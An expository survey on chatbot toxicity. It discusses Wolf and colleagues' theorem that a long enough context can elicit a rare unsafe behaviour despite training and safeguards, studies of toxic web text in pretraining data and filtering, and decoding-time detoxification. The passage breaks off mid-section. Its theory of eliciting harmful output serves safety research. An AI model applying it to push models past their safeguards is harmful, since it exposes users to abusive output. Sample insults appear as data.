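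Wolf and colleagues conclude that training can't protect a model against every prompt if it makes a bad behaviour rare without removing it. They reach similar conclusions about two common safeguards, fixed instructions at the start of a conversation and choosing the best of several sampled replies. Both lengthen the context that the theorem guarantees will produce the behaviour, but neither makes such a context impossible. The model's own civil replies also help, because they become part of the conversation and count as evidence for the well-behaved component.

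The behaviour score is closely related to the unsafe mass, u. If every safe reply scores +1 and every unsafe reply scores −1, the average score is 1 − 2u, which is 0.70 in the noisy neighbour example. An average below zero means more than half of the replies are unsafe.

### Objections to the premises

Scoring sentences individually ignores the surrounding conversation, as Perspective does when it scores replies. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that real scoring is more ambiguous than their framework assumes and can depend on the length of the text being scored. They suggest scoring paragraphs instead of sentences, which would change the numbers in the theorem but not its form. Scoring a reply together with the conversation would be a larger change, because the context would then affect a component's score by changing both what text the component produces and how any given text is scored.

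The mixture premise has a deeper problem, which is that a distribution doesn't determine its own components. All three of these mixtures reproduce the noisy neighbour distribution, up to rounding:

| Reply | Mixture A: ill-behaved (weight 0.15) | A: well-behaved | Mixture B: ill-behaved (weight 0.20) | B: well-behaved | Mixture C: ill-behaved (weight 0.10) | C: well-behaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
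| "That sounds exhausting…" | 0 | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.67 |
| "Your building…" | 0 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.28 |
| "Stop whining…" | 0.67 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| "No wonder…" | 0.33 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

Mixture A is the exact split. In mixture B, a quarter of the ill-behaved component's replies are civil, and in mixture C the well-behaved component occasionally insults the user. The ill-behaved component has a negative average score in all three. We could not tell which mixture is right from any number of sampled replies, so "the unsafe distribution" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to obtain it.

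Wolf and colleagues suggest treating the text from each kind of source in the training data as one component, and grouping the sources into ill-behaved and well-behaved. This is sound for the training data itself, but a trained network only approximates that data, and fine-tuning then changes the network in ways that need not correspond to reweighting the original sources.

The theorem also requires more than some unsafe mass: the model must have an ill-behaved component that stays distinct and stays bad. A chatbot that ignores the conversation and always draws from the same four replies could have an unsafe mass of 0.15, but no context could raise it. One can still write its behaviour as a mixture, for example by separating the conversations in which its first reply is an insult from the rest. But the two components behave identically after that first reply, so further text gives no evidence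 about which component is producing it, and the distinguishability premise fails.

### Do language models update like a mixture?

If a mixture reproduces a model's probabilities for all whole texts, the updating formula always holds, because it is Bayes' rule applied to those probabilities. But the components may not correspond to anything recognisable, such as the abusive and civil parts of the web, and evidence for them may not accumulate as it would for an ideal reader.

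*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested one consequence of ideal updating. Suppose a model reads the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and predicts the result of another patient. If it first invents results for more patients, its prediction should stay the same on average, because invented results add no information. In experiments with simple artificial data, models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 broke this rule in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short invented sequences but drifted over longer ones.

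The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a model treats the order of its observations as irrelevant if and only if its predictions are those of a Bayesian mixture of sources that each produce independent observations. The drift therefore shows that the models were not mixtures of this kind. But the order of sentences in a conversation matters, so the test may not rule out a mixture of sources that write connected text.

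Newer models do better at Bayesian calculation when they can reason step by step. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked language models to identify one of eight fictional classes of protein from test results, with all the necessary probabilities in the prompt. Without reasoning, five models from different families all strayed far from the correct answer after a few results. With reasoning switched on, the three models that have a reasoning mode came close to the exact answer in the simpler version of the task. Filbry and colleagues measured probabilities that the models stated when asked to do a calculation, so a model could do perfectly on this test and still become ruder or politer in conversation in a way that doesn't match any mixture.

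*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence. They measured how Llama-3.1-8B's yes-or-no answers changed as evidence for a particular persona accumulated in the context. The probability of a persona-consistent answer rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off, as Bayes' rule predicts when one hypothesis overtakes another. Their formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers in conditions not used to fit it. But each additional piece of evidence counted for less than the one before, whereas in the simplest ideal mixture equal pieces of evidence count equally.

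Suppose, for illustration, that discounting made the total evidence in the five-to-one example grow with the square root of the number of sentences. The weight of the ill-behaved source after three sentences would then be 14 per cent instead of 56, and it would take nine sentences to pass 50 per cent. Because the total would still grow without limit, discounting would delay the outcome that Wolf and colleagues describe but not prevent it. They extend their theorem to evidence that weakens gradually.

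For ordinary language, nobody knows the correct Bayesian answer to compare a model's output with. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) makes this point about earlier studies, which could not distinguish Bayesian computation from learned shortcuts that imitate it. *Position* (2026), a paper on systems of AI agents, adds that it is often unclear which single set of hypotheses a pretrained model should update. Bigelow and colleagues' results are good evidence that updating between two hypotheses is a useful approximation for short answers from small models, but they don't establish that full responses come from two stable sources.

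### Finite contexts and the difficulty of finding them

A real model accepts a limited amount of text, so the theorem applies in practice only if the prompt it guarantees fits within that limit. Wolf and colleagues note that a cap on prompt length could in theory act as a safeguard. For Llama 2 models and two behaviours, agreeableness and hostility to immigration, they estimated the prior weight of the ill-behaved component at between about 1 in 66 million and 1 in 11 trillion, and β at between 5 and 20 per sentence. If these estimates are right, the guaranteed prompt is short, and a cap would have to be very tight to help.

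The estimates are rough, however, because nobody can extract the true ill-behaved component from a model. Wolf and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on examples of each behaviour and used those models as substitutes. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of statements probably differs from the original in format and vocabulary as well as in behaviour. All of these differences count towards β, so the substitute would be easier to distinguish than the real component, and the guaranteed length would be too short.

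The substitutes also gave a β about five times larger for Llama 2's chat version than for its base model. From this, Wolf and colleagues conjecture that preference training makes bad behaviour rarer but also more distinct, so that less evidence is needed to elicit it.

Proving that a harmful context exists also does not show how hard it is to find. There are vastly more possible contexts than anyone could try, and ordinary users might never come across a harmful one. Wolf and colleagues observed Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter chat model shift towards bad behaviour roughly as their theory predicts, but the experiment does not show how often this would happen in normal use, or in later models with different training. The theorem also concerns only a model on its own. A developer who runs a separate classifier on prompts and responses can block an unsafe response before it reaches the user.

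### Three meanings of "subspace"

Papers on chatbot safety sometimes speak of an unsafe "subspace", and the word can refer to three quite different objects.

| Object | What it consists of | Example | What one can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set of responses | Texts | The two insults to the noisy neighbour's victim | Check whether a response belongs to it; add up the probabilities of its members |
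| Component distribution | A probability for every response | The ill-behaved component of mixture B: 0.15, 0.10, 0.50, 0.25 | Draw samples from it; average it with another distribution |
| Linear subspace | Vectors of hidden-state numbers | All combinations of an insult direction and a threat direction | Add and scale its members; remove it from a hidden state |

Khalatbari and colleagues describe steering a chatbot away from the "unsafe subspace", by which they mean the output distribution of a model fine-tuned on toxic text. They don't define a vector space. Interpretability researchers use "subspace" in its mathematical sense, for the linear subspaces they find in a network's hidden states.

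A linear subspace contains every sum and every multiple of its members. It therefore has a basis, a minimal set of vectors whose combinations produce all the others, and a dimension, the number of vectors in the basis. In the smallest DialoGPT, where a hidden state has 768 numbers, two directions that are not multiples of each other span a subspace of dimension two. A detoxification method that removes this subspace from the hidden states changes two dimensions and leaves the other 766 unchanged.

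A set of texts has no basis or dimension because texts cannot be added or scaled. For example, no text is minus three times "Stop whining, you idiot" or the sum of that insult and the advice about quiet hours. Joining two texts end to end is not addition in this sense, because their order matters and appending more text cannot cancel out the first.

Distributions are closer to vectors, since each can be written as a list of numbers, one for each response. The distributions that give probability only to unsafe responses then lie in a space with one dimension per unsafe response, which is two in the example and an astronomical number for a real chatbot. This is the exact split in another notation, and it gives no reason to expect that a few directions inside the network control the unsafe responses. Distributions also don't form a linear subspace, because three times a distribution is not a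 distribution, and the mixtures of two components form only the line segment between them.

### Linking the three

The three objects could still correspond to one another in a particular model, but researchers would have to show it.

To link a component distribution to the unsafe set, researchers would first need to obtain the component by a stated method, such as fine-tuning on toxic text. They could then check, in new conversations, that most of its responses are unsafe. They would also need to estimate the component's weight from the conversation alone and show that this weight predicts the model's probability of giving an unsafe response.

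Linking a component to the hidden states would require a direction along which the hidden state moves as the component's weight changes. Bigelow and colleagues come closest to showing this. They start from the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network represents each concept as a direction and that a hidden state is approximately a sum of these directions. They derive from it that steering should add a fixed amount to the log odds, whatever the conversation. Steering that adds the natural logarithm of 5, about 1.6, would then have the same effect as one more five-to-one sentence.

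Their measurements with Llama-3.1-8B fit this prediction for moderate amounts of steering, and the effects of steering and context added together as expected. The pattern did not hold under very strong steering. Steering also usually worked at only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect on some models, including phi-4-mini-instruct.

Yes-or-no answers are also a weak test because, with only two possible answers, any change in their probabilities looks like a change in the weights of two components. With full responses, steering could raise the weight of an ill-behaved component, or it could distort both components and produce replies that neither would give. A stronger test would check whether the steered distribution over full responses lies on the line segment between the two component distributions.

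Directions may also not match components one to one. In an experiment on how models represent concepts such as emotions in stories, steering towards sadness also changed the model's estimate of anger (*Stories in Space*, 2026). If insults and threats overlap in this way, a change along one direction would shift the weights of both.

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* that common methods of preference training estimate a divergence between the distributions of preferred and less preferred responses, and that this moves the hidden states of safe and harmful prompts apart. They found that the two groups of prompts formed more clearly separated clusters after training, and that models with wider separation were more resistant to attacks. *f-GRPO and Beyond* (2026) reports the same increase in separation for a 7-billion-parameter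 Qwen model.

These clusters are groups of prompts, though, and a well-trained model refuses most harmful prompts. A hidden state in the harmful cluster can therefore precede a refusal, which is a safe response. The clusters are also not linear subspaces. A single direction can separate two clusters even when the members of each vary along hundreds of other directions.

To link a linear subspace to unsafe responses themselves, researchers would have to estimate the subspace from some conversations, remove it from the hidden states in others, and compare the new response distribution with p_safe. If the chatbot stopped insulting the user with the noisy neighbour but gave the first reply every time, the subspace would also contain something that the safe replies need.

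## How toxic web text shapes the model

Wolf and colleagues suggest that the ill-behaved component of a language model might come from ill-behaved sources in its training data. Some researchers test this by comparing web text with the output of models trained on it. A chatbot that agrees with offensive remarks as Reddit users do may have learned this from Reddit, but it might also follow the tone of any conversation. Other researchers change the training text, for example by deleting toxic pages, and compare the resulting models. These experiments are better evidence of cause and effect, but training models is expensive, so the researchers use small models.

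### Toxic text in web corpora

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score two collections for toxicity: WebText, on which OpenAI trained GPT-2, and OpenWebText, a public imitation of it. Each contains about 8 million web documents that Reddit users linked to. Documents that scored 0.5 or more made up 4.3 per cent of WebText and 2.1 per cent of OpenWebText, or roughly 340,000 and 170,000 documents. WebText had the higher share even though OpenAI had excluded links from a list of offensive forums.

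At least 212,000 OpenWebText documents came from links on forums that Reddit has banned or quarantined (restricted to users who ask for access), and these documents were more toxic than the rest. GPT-2's training data included at least 40,000 documents linked from The_Donald, a quarantined forum, and 4,000 linked from WhiteRights, a banned one. News sites with a poor record for accuracy also had a larger share of toxic pages.

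Such estimates depend heavily on the corpus and the method. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) also used Perspective in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, but on C4, a collection of pages from Common Crawl. Text with a score above 0.5 made up 24 per cent of it. If that figure measures the amount of text, the share of toxic documents would be lower, around 10 per cent, because highly toxic documents in C4 are about 2.5 times as long as the average. That is still several times the share in OpenWebText. Books scored as the most toxic part of the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, but novels contain swearing and sex scenes, so a high score is not always a sign of abuse.

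*Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) describes a newer audit, with finer labels, of 3 million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and the more recent web collection FineWeb. An automatic annotator labelled each page as safe, topical or toxic for each of five kinds of harm, so that pages that only discuss a harmful subject would not count as toxic. Most pages were safe. The researchers then trained smaller classifiers on these labels. Most of the classifiers' false alarms were on pages that report on harm, so filtering with them would probably remove some journalism.

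### Agreement with offensive comments

Baheti and colleagues collected 2,000 Reddit threads, half sampled at random and half ending in a comment that a classifier had flagged as offensive. Of people's replies to offensive comments, 42 per cent agreed with the comment, compared with 13 per cent of replies to safe comments. An automatic analysis of 5 million threads from a six-month period also found about a threefold difference. Baheti and colleagues suspect that users who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply.

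DialoGPT was almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. If Baheti and colleagues are right that users who disagree with offensive comments tend not to reply, this is a side effect of training on Reddit conversations. The data contains replies only from people who chose to answer, and the chatbot imitates them in every conversation because it can't stay silent.

GPT-3 showed a similar twofold difference, although OpenAI did not train it specifically on Reddit conversations. But its prompt described the text as a conversation between people on Reddit, which may have led it to imitate Reddit users. The two models also resembled Reddit users only partly, since their offensive replies were mostly aimed at individuals and women, while Reddit users insulted both individuals and many demographic groups.

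The labels for whether a reply agrees with a comment are noisy. Alpha, the measure of agreement between annotators, was only 0.18 for the chatbots' replies, and about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies made little sense in context. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between offensive and safe threads, not create one. A bigger worry is that annotators might have labeled any reply that matched the tone of an offensive comment as agreeing with it.

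Baheti and colleagues then tried to correct the behaviour with different training data. They fine-tuned one version of DialoGPT on replies from the 5 million threads that classifiers had marked as safe and neutral (neither agreeing nor disagreeing with the previous comment). They trained another version on a mixture of replies labelled for offensiveness and agreement, and set the labels to "safe" and "neutral" when the chatbot generated text. Two annotators judged the replies to 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, and a third settled their disagreements.

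| Chatbot | Replies that agreed | Offensive replies | Plausible replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 21.2% | 26.0% | 65.2% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies | 17.2% | 18.4% | 77.2% |
| DialoGPT, fine-tuned with labels | 21.6% | 22.8% | 84.0% |
| BlenderBot | 26.0% | 13.6% | 91.2% |

Compared with the original DialoGPT, the model fine-tuned on safe and neutral replies produced 19 per cent fewer agreeing replies (43, down from 53) and 29 per cent fewer offensive ones (46, down from 65). The absolute changes are small, and chance could easily produce the fall in agreement in samples of this size. The fall in offensive replies is somewhat better evidence that fine-tuning had an effect.

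BlenderBot gave the fewest offensive replies but agreed with offensive comments most often, frequently with openings such as "I know right?". Its fine-tuning on polite conversations may have taught it to be agreeable whatever the other person said. In an automatic test of DialoGPT, fine-tuning on safe replies alone also raised agreement, from 13.8 to 18.4 per cent, even as it cut the share of offensive replies from 29.6 to 16.0 per cent.

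### Removing toxic text

Gehman and colleagues also tested the effect of training data directly. They trained one copy of GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents from OpenWebText and another on toxic ones, using about 150,000 documents. For non-toxic prompts, the original model's toxicity probability was 0.48. It fell to 0.23 after training on non-toxic documents and rose to 0.77 after training on toxic ones. Both copies started from the same model, so the choice of documents almost certainly caused the difference. But this experiment can't show how GPT-2 would have behaved if it had never seen toxic text.

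Longpre and colleagues addressed that question by training models with 1.5 billion parameters from scratch. They first filtered C4 by removing all documents above a certain Perspective score or, in one run, the least toxic documents. They measured each model's toxicity probability before fine-tuning it to answer questions and to detect toxic text. The last two columns give the change in average performance relative to the model trained on all the data.

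| Documents removed | Data left | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, other prompts | Question answering | Toxicity detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| Score above 0.9 | 95% | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.7% | −0.9% |
| Score above 0.7 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.35 | −1.2% | −1.6% |
| Score above 0.5 | 76% | 0.65 | 0.30 | −2.0% | −1.8% |
| Score above 0.3 | 61% | 0.55 | 0.20 | −2.7% | −5.2% |
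| Score below 0.06 | 92% | 0.88 | 0.50 | +1.7% | +1.4% |

Toxic output fell steadily as the filter became stricter, which is strong evidence that toxic text in pretraining makes toxic output more likely. If all the non-toxic prompts were equally risky, the strictest filter, which removed 39 per cent of the data, would have reduced the share of toxic continuations from about 2.1 to 0.9 per cent. Some toxic output remained even with this filter. A document with a low overall score can still contain an insult, and a toxic prompt gives the model something to imitate.

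Filtering also made the models worse at answering questions. Longpre and colleagues note that this may be because the models had less data. The last row of the table suggests that the amount of data is not the whole explanation, since removing the least toxic 8 per cent of C4 improved performance.

The losses in toxicity detection are harder to interpret because the experiment used only one training run for each filter. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of detection scores for the unfiltered model, which differ by up to 1.9 points on the same test. Most losses with mild filters are about that size. The strictest filter had a clearer effect, lowering the score on one hate speech detection test from 84 to 76. These losses remained after fine-tuning on labelled examples, so a developer may not be able to make up for missing toxic text later with a small dataset.

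Other common filters can make toxicity worse. Many developers keep web pages that resemble Wikipedia or books and discard the rest as low quality. When Longpre and colleagues applied such a filter to C4, question answering improved, but toxic output rose by 7 to 11 per cent on a combined measure. Toxic output also rose by about 10 per cent when they removed the highest-quality text instead. Swearing in books could explain the first increase but not the second, and the researchers have no explanation that covers both.

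### C4's word blocklist

The original version of C4 used a much cruder filter, which deleted every page containing any word on a public list of obscene and offensive terms. Longpre and colleagues started from a version without this filter to test it separately. The blocklist removed 21 per cent of C4 and reduced toxic output by 26 per cent on the combined measure. Filtering out documents with a Perspective score above 0.7 achieved almost the same reduction, 24 per cent, but removed only 14 per cent of the data.

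A word list cannot distinguish a page that uses a slur from one that explains it, and it misses hateful pages that contain none of its words. Two 2021 audits of C4, both cited by Longpre and colleagues, reached opposite recommendations. Dodge and colleagues found that the filtered data contained little English text from American minority communities or from countries such as India and Nigeria, and advised against filtering. Luccioni and Viviano found that a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit text remained, and called for better filters. These findings are compatible because the same filter can delete harmless text and miss hateful text.

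A classifier such as Perspective would avoid some of these mistakes, but it has its own biases. Gehman and colleagues warn that filtering with Perspective could remove a disproportionate amount of text by African American authors, since it flags their dialect too often. A model trained on the filtered text might then work less well for people who write in that dialect. Longpre and colleagues report that earlier studies found detoxification, including data filtering, can make models worse at predicting text from under-represented communities.

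### Newer filters and rewriting

Filtering remains common despite these problems. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examines 55 technical reports on language models and their training data and identifies eight strategies for removing harmful text. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent case in which developers automatically filtered sexually explicit and similar content out of the pretraining data. They also trained a separate version of the model for safety and used it, together with a more capable version, to teach the final model. Because they used both methods, it is impossible to tell from Beam's behaviour how much the filter contributed.

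*IF-GUIDE* (2025), a paper on detoxification during training, includes two filters for comparison. One removes text that contains words from a list. The other removes text that Detoxify scores above 0.25 and replaces it with clean text. This keeps the amount of training data constant, which avoids one difficulty in interpreting Longpre and colleagues' results. The researchers describe the Detoxify filter as a best case because they also use Detoxify to grade the finished model.

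*Safety Pretraining* (2025) trains classifiers to score web text for safety, then rephrases harmful text with an explanation of why it is harmful. This aims to keep historical facts and scientific information that ordinary filters would delete.

*Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a method that uses the response distribution more directly. A large language model rewrites each toxic passage. A small model fine-tuned on toxic text identifies tokens to avoid, and the program lowers their logits as the large model writes. The paper reports that this lowers toxicity in both the dataset and models trained on it, while mostly preserving the original meaning. However, the rewritten passages lose value as examples of toxic language, which could matter if a model needs such examples to recognise toxicity.

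### Labelling toxic text

Labels offer a way to keep the examples without encouraging the model to imitate them. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023) compares five ways of using a reward model during pretraining. The most successful was conditional training, which marks text as good or bad according to the reward model's score. The network learns two conditional distributions,

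p(text | good) and p(text | bad)

and the developer supplies the "good" label when the model is in use. In the terms of the latent mixture, the label tells the network which source it is reading, so the network does not have to infer the source from the text alone.

Conditional training usually matched ordinary pretraining on capability while producing text that agreed much better with human preferences. It also beat filtering on most measures, although filtering did better on HumanEval, a programming test. Unlikelihood training, which directly lowers the probability of bad text, held up better when the researchers tried to provoke toxic output.

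Labels have worked less well in some other experiments. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents with toxicity labels and then supplied the "non-toxic" label, its toxicity probability for non-toxic prompts fell only from 0.48 to 0.44. They also tested CTRL, a model that accepts labels for sources of text, and its toxicity probability fell from 0.50 to 0.44 when they used the Wikipedia label instead of the web page label. Such weak effects are consistent with a mixture model, because the label is only one piece of evidence about the source and the prompt can outweigh it. The success of conditional training may depend on using labels throughout pretraining, but these experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

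### Adding toxic text on purpose

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that toxic pretraining text can make the final model less toxic. They interpret the drawbacks of filtering that Longpre and colleagues found as a sign that a model trained on filtered text represents toxicity poorly. Developers rarely release a base model without further training, so Li and colleagues propose judging the pretraining data by how the model behaves after detoxification.

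Their explanation starts from the limited space in a network's hidden states. A network has to represent more features of text than a hidden state has dimensions, so the directions for different features can't all be at right angles to each other. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature i as its largest overlap with any other feature:

E(i) = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Here vᵢ and vⱼ are the features' directions, scaled to a length of 1. An entanglement of 0 means vᵢ is at right angles to every other direction, and an entanglement of 1 means it lies along the same line as another one. If the entanglement is 0.8, moving the hidden state one unit along vᵢ also moves it 0.8 units forwards or backwards along another feature's direction, so removing toxicity could damage something unrelated.

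Li and colleagues tested this idea on a tiny network that had to learn 12 features with hidden states of only four numbers, which forces at least one feature to have an entanglement of at least √(8/44), or about 0.43. They produced the training text with three simple random generators and varied how much came from one of them. When that generator supplied little text, its features were more entangled than the others. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards 0.8, the average for the other features. The experiment supports the idea that rare features are harder to separate, but a network this small is a very rough model of a real one.

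For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on C4 and posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan. Across versions of the model, they kept the amount of C4 text the same and raised the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 per cent in steps of 5 percentage points. They trained each version twice from different random starting points.

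The 4chan text did little harm to the models' general abilities. With equal amounts of training text, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, ranged from 31.2 per cent with no 4chan text to 32.8 per cent with a 20 per cent share. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the test may be too hard to be a useful measure of such small models. The models detected toxic text better as the share of 4chan text increased, in line with Longpre and colleagues' results.

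Li and colleagues also trained a toxicity probe for each of the network's attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. On average, the probes were more accurate in the model trained on 25 per cent 4chan text than in the one trained on none, but by only 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval). The increase in the number of heads with high accuracy was more important, because the team's steering method uses only the most accurate heads.

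They then looked at the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to the toxicity direction in each model, and counted about 6 toxic tokens in the clean model's list and 11 in the other's. Both lists are full of unrelated fragments and include names of groups, such as "Gay" in the clean model's list and "Jews" in the other's. The directions may therefore partly track which groups a text mentions, an error that toxicity classifiers also make.

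### Detoxifying the 4chan models

For the main test, Li and colleagues gave the models 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts. Perspective scored the output from 0 to 100. The researchers also measured each model's loss on ordinary web text to see how much detoxification damaged its ability to predict language. The table compares the clean model with the model trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. Steering shifted the output of 30 attention heads by a weak, medium or strong amount. Preference training used DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

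| Treatment | Clean: ToxiGen | Clean: RealToxicityPrompts | Clean: loss | 10% 4chan: ToxiGen | 10% 4chan: RealToxicityPrompts | 10% 4chan: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
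| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the 4chan text made the model clearly more toxic, as expected from Longpre and colleagues' results. But after any of the treatments, it was less toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, its ToxiGen score was less than half the clean model's, and its loss was almost the same.

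Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the 4chan model much worse at predicting text, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23 and its perplexity from about 14 to 25. The same steering strength did less damage to the clean model, so comparing the two at equal strength makes the 4chan model look better than it is. Comparing them at similar loss is fairer. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the clean model's 2.88 with strong steering. At these settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts therefore exists with weak steering but disappears when steering is strong enough to damage the model's predictions.

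The preference training results support the argument better. On RealToxicityPrompts, preference training lowered the 4chan model's score from 46.1 to 13.0 but the clean model's only from 31.2 to 29.7, and the two models ended with nearly equal losses. Preference training is also closer to how developers make real assistants. After instruction fine-tuning, by contrast, the models differed by only about two points on each test.

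Under steering, toxicity was lowest with a 10 per cent share of 4chan text and rose at higher shares, although it stayed below the clean model's level. After preference training, it was lowest at shares of 10 to 15 per cent. Li and colleagues chose the 10 per cent model for their main comparison because it had done best under steering on ToxiGen, so its ToxiGen results probably look slightly too good.

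Li and colleagues also pretrained models on text with toxicity labels, using two methods from earlier work. The labels lowered the ToxiGen score to between 19 and 22, but the RealToxicityPrompts score only to between 28 and 30, compared with 31 for the clean model. Weak steering of the 4chan model gave lower scores on both datasets and a lower loss than the labels did.

### What remains unproven about toxic data

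Li and colleagues' experiments are too narrow to support their claim to have given a "definitive answer" on whether developers should filter toxic text. They used one architecture with a billion parameters and trained it on at most 25.7 billion tokens, whereas developers now use trillions.

This difference in scale could reverse the practical conclusion. The largest dose of 4chan text in the experiment was about 5.6 billion tokens. If a filter left one toxic token in a thousand in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, the model would still train on 10 billion toxic tokens. A large model trained on filtered text might therefore already have enough examples to represent toxicity well. This depends on whether the share of toxic text or its total amount matters more, and the experiments do not separate the two.

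Another weakness is that all the toxic text comes from one 4chan board, whose posts share a vocabulary, a format and a set of political obsessions. A network can learn to recognise these posts as a distinct source, and steering may work by moving the model away from that source. Toxic text on the wider web is more varied and often appears in the middle of ordinary pages, so it may not produce a direction as useful for steering. An experiment with several toxic sources, one of them reserved for testing, could show whether the model had learned about toxicity in general or mainly about 4chan.

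The clean model is also an imperfect comparison, because C4 still contains some hate speech despite its blocklist, as Luccioni and Viviano found. The experiment therefore compares a little toxic text with a lot of it. The final versions of the 4chan models also trained on more text than the clean model, because the researchers added posts without removing anything. Perspective, the tool used to grade the output, tends to miss implicit hate, which is the kind of text the ToxiGen dataset was designed for, so a low score after steering could partly mean that hostile text had become more polite.

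Even if the results hold for larger models, they concern only rude and hateful language. The case for keeping dangerous technical instructions in the training data would need separate evidence. The results also matter only to developers who will detoxify the model and can make sure that users get the detoxified version. Anyone who releases a base model has a good reason to filter, since 4chan text raised the base model's toxicity on both tests. The evidence against aggressive filtering is stronger for an assistant that will go through preference training anyway, because filtering can remove minority dialects, weaken hate speech detection and perhaps make the remaining toxicity harder to train away.

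## Changing token probabilities during generation

Filtering or labelling the training text requires training a new model. A developer with a trained model can instead leave its weights unchanged and adjust the token probabilities during generation. The ideal result is p_safe, the model's own distribution with the unsafe responses removed and the rest scaled up. An exact formula produces p_safe one token at a time, but one of its terms would take far too much computation for a real model. The methods below estimate that term in different ways.

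### The exact rule

Let S(text) be the probability that the response will turn out safe if the model continues from this text in its usual way. At each step, the model picks candidate token v and then finishes safely with probability p(v) × S(text + v). Adding this up over all candidates gives the probability of finishing safely by any route, which is S(text). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives the probability of v among safe responses only:

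p(v | text, safe) = p(v | text) × S(text + v) / S(text)

The denominator is the same for every candidate, so the program can multiply each probability by the candidate's S and rescale the results to add up to 1. When the new token probabilities are multiplied together over a whole response, each S in a numerator cancels the same S in the next denominator. The product is p(y|x)/(1 − u) for a safe response and zero for an unsafe one, which is p_safe.

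*TRACE Back from the Future* (Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives this rule for any attribute that a classifier can score. If the classifier returns a probability instead of a yes or no, S is the average score of all possible continuations, and the rule makes low-scoring responses rarer without excluding them. In both cases, S is a sum over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with the length of the remaining text.

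### Why scoring single words fails

Suppose a user mentions new neighbours from abroad, and the model has so far replied "I'm not prejudiced,". Suppose the next token is either "but" or "and", and that 70 per cent of the continuations after "but" are unsafe, compared with 10 per cent after "and".

| Next token | Model's probability | S | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "but" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.57 |
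| "and" | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.43 |

A program that scores words one at a time would treat these two alike, because neither is offensive. Penalising "but" wouldn't work either, because the word is harmless after "I'd love to help,". The two differ only in text the model has not yet written.

A filter that blocks only offensive words acts too late. It would still let 80 per cent of the replies continue with "but", and then force the model to finish the sentence without the blocked words. The model might express the same prejudice politely, which the filter would miss.

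### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling avoids computing S. The program draws a complete response, runs a safety classifier on it and starts again if the classifier flags it. With a perfect classifier, the first response to pass has exactly the distribution p_safe.

The average number of draws is 1/(1 − u), where u is the unsafe mass. This is 1.18 in the noisy neighbour example, 2 when u is 50 per cent and 100 when u is 99 per cent. The user also sees nothing until a complete response has passed.

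Rejection sampling with a real classifier lets some unsafe responses through. With Perspective's error rates on Dinan and colleagues' 500 messages, it would reduce the probability of an unsafe response only from 15 per cent to about 11 per cent. The methods that change token probabilities also make errors, because they learn from labelled examples or classifiers.

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested a version that always draws ten responses and returns the one that a classifier scores as least toxic. This worked poorly on toxic prompts because GPT-2 rarely continued them without toxicity. If each response has a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe, for example, all ten will be unsafe about 35 per cent of the time.

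### Learning from labelled comments

People have labelled millions of online comments for toxicity, and these comments show which openings tend to end badly. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, use them to train a class-conditional model, a language model that receives a label such as "toxic" before each text. The model can then assign two probabilities to any text, one for each label. If the labels are equally common, Bayes' rule gives

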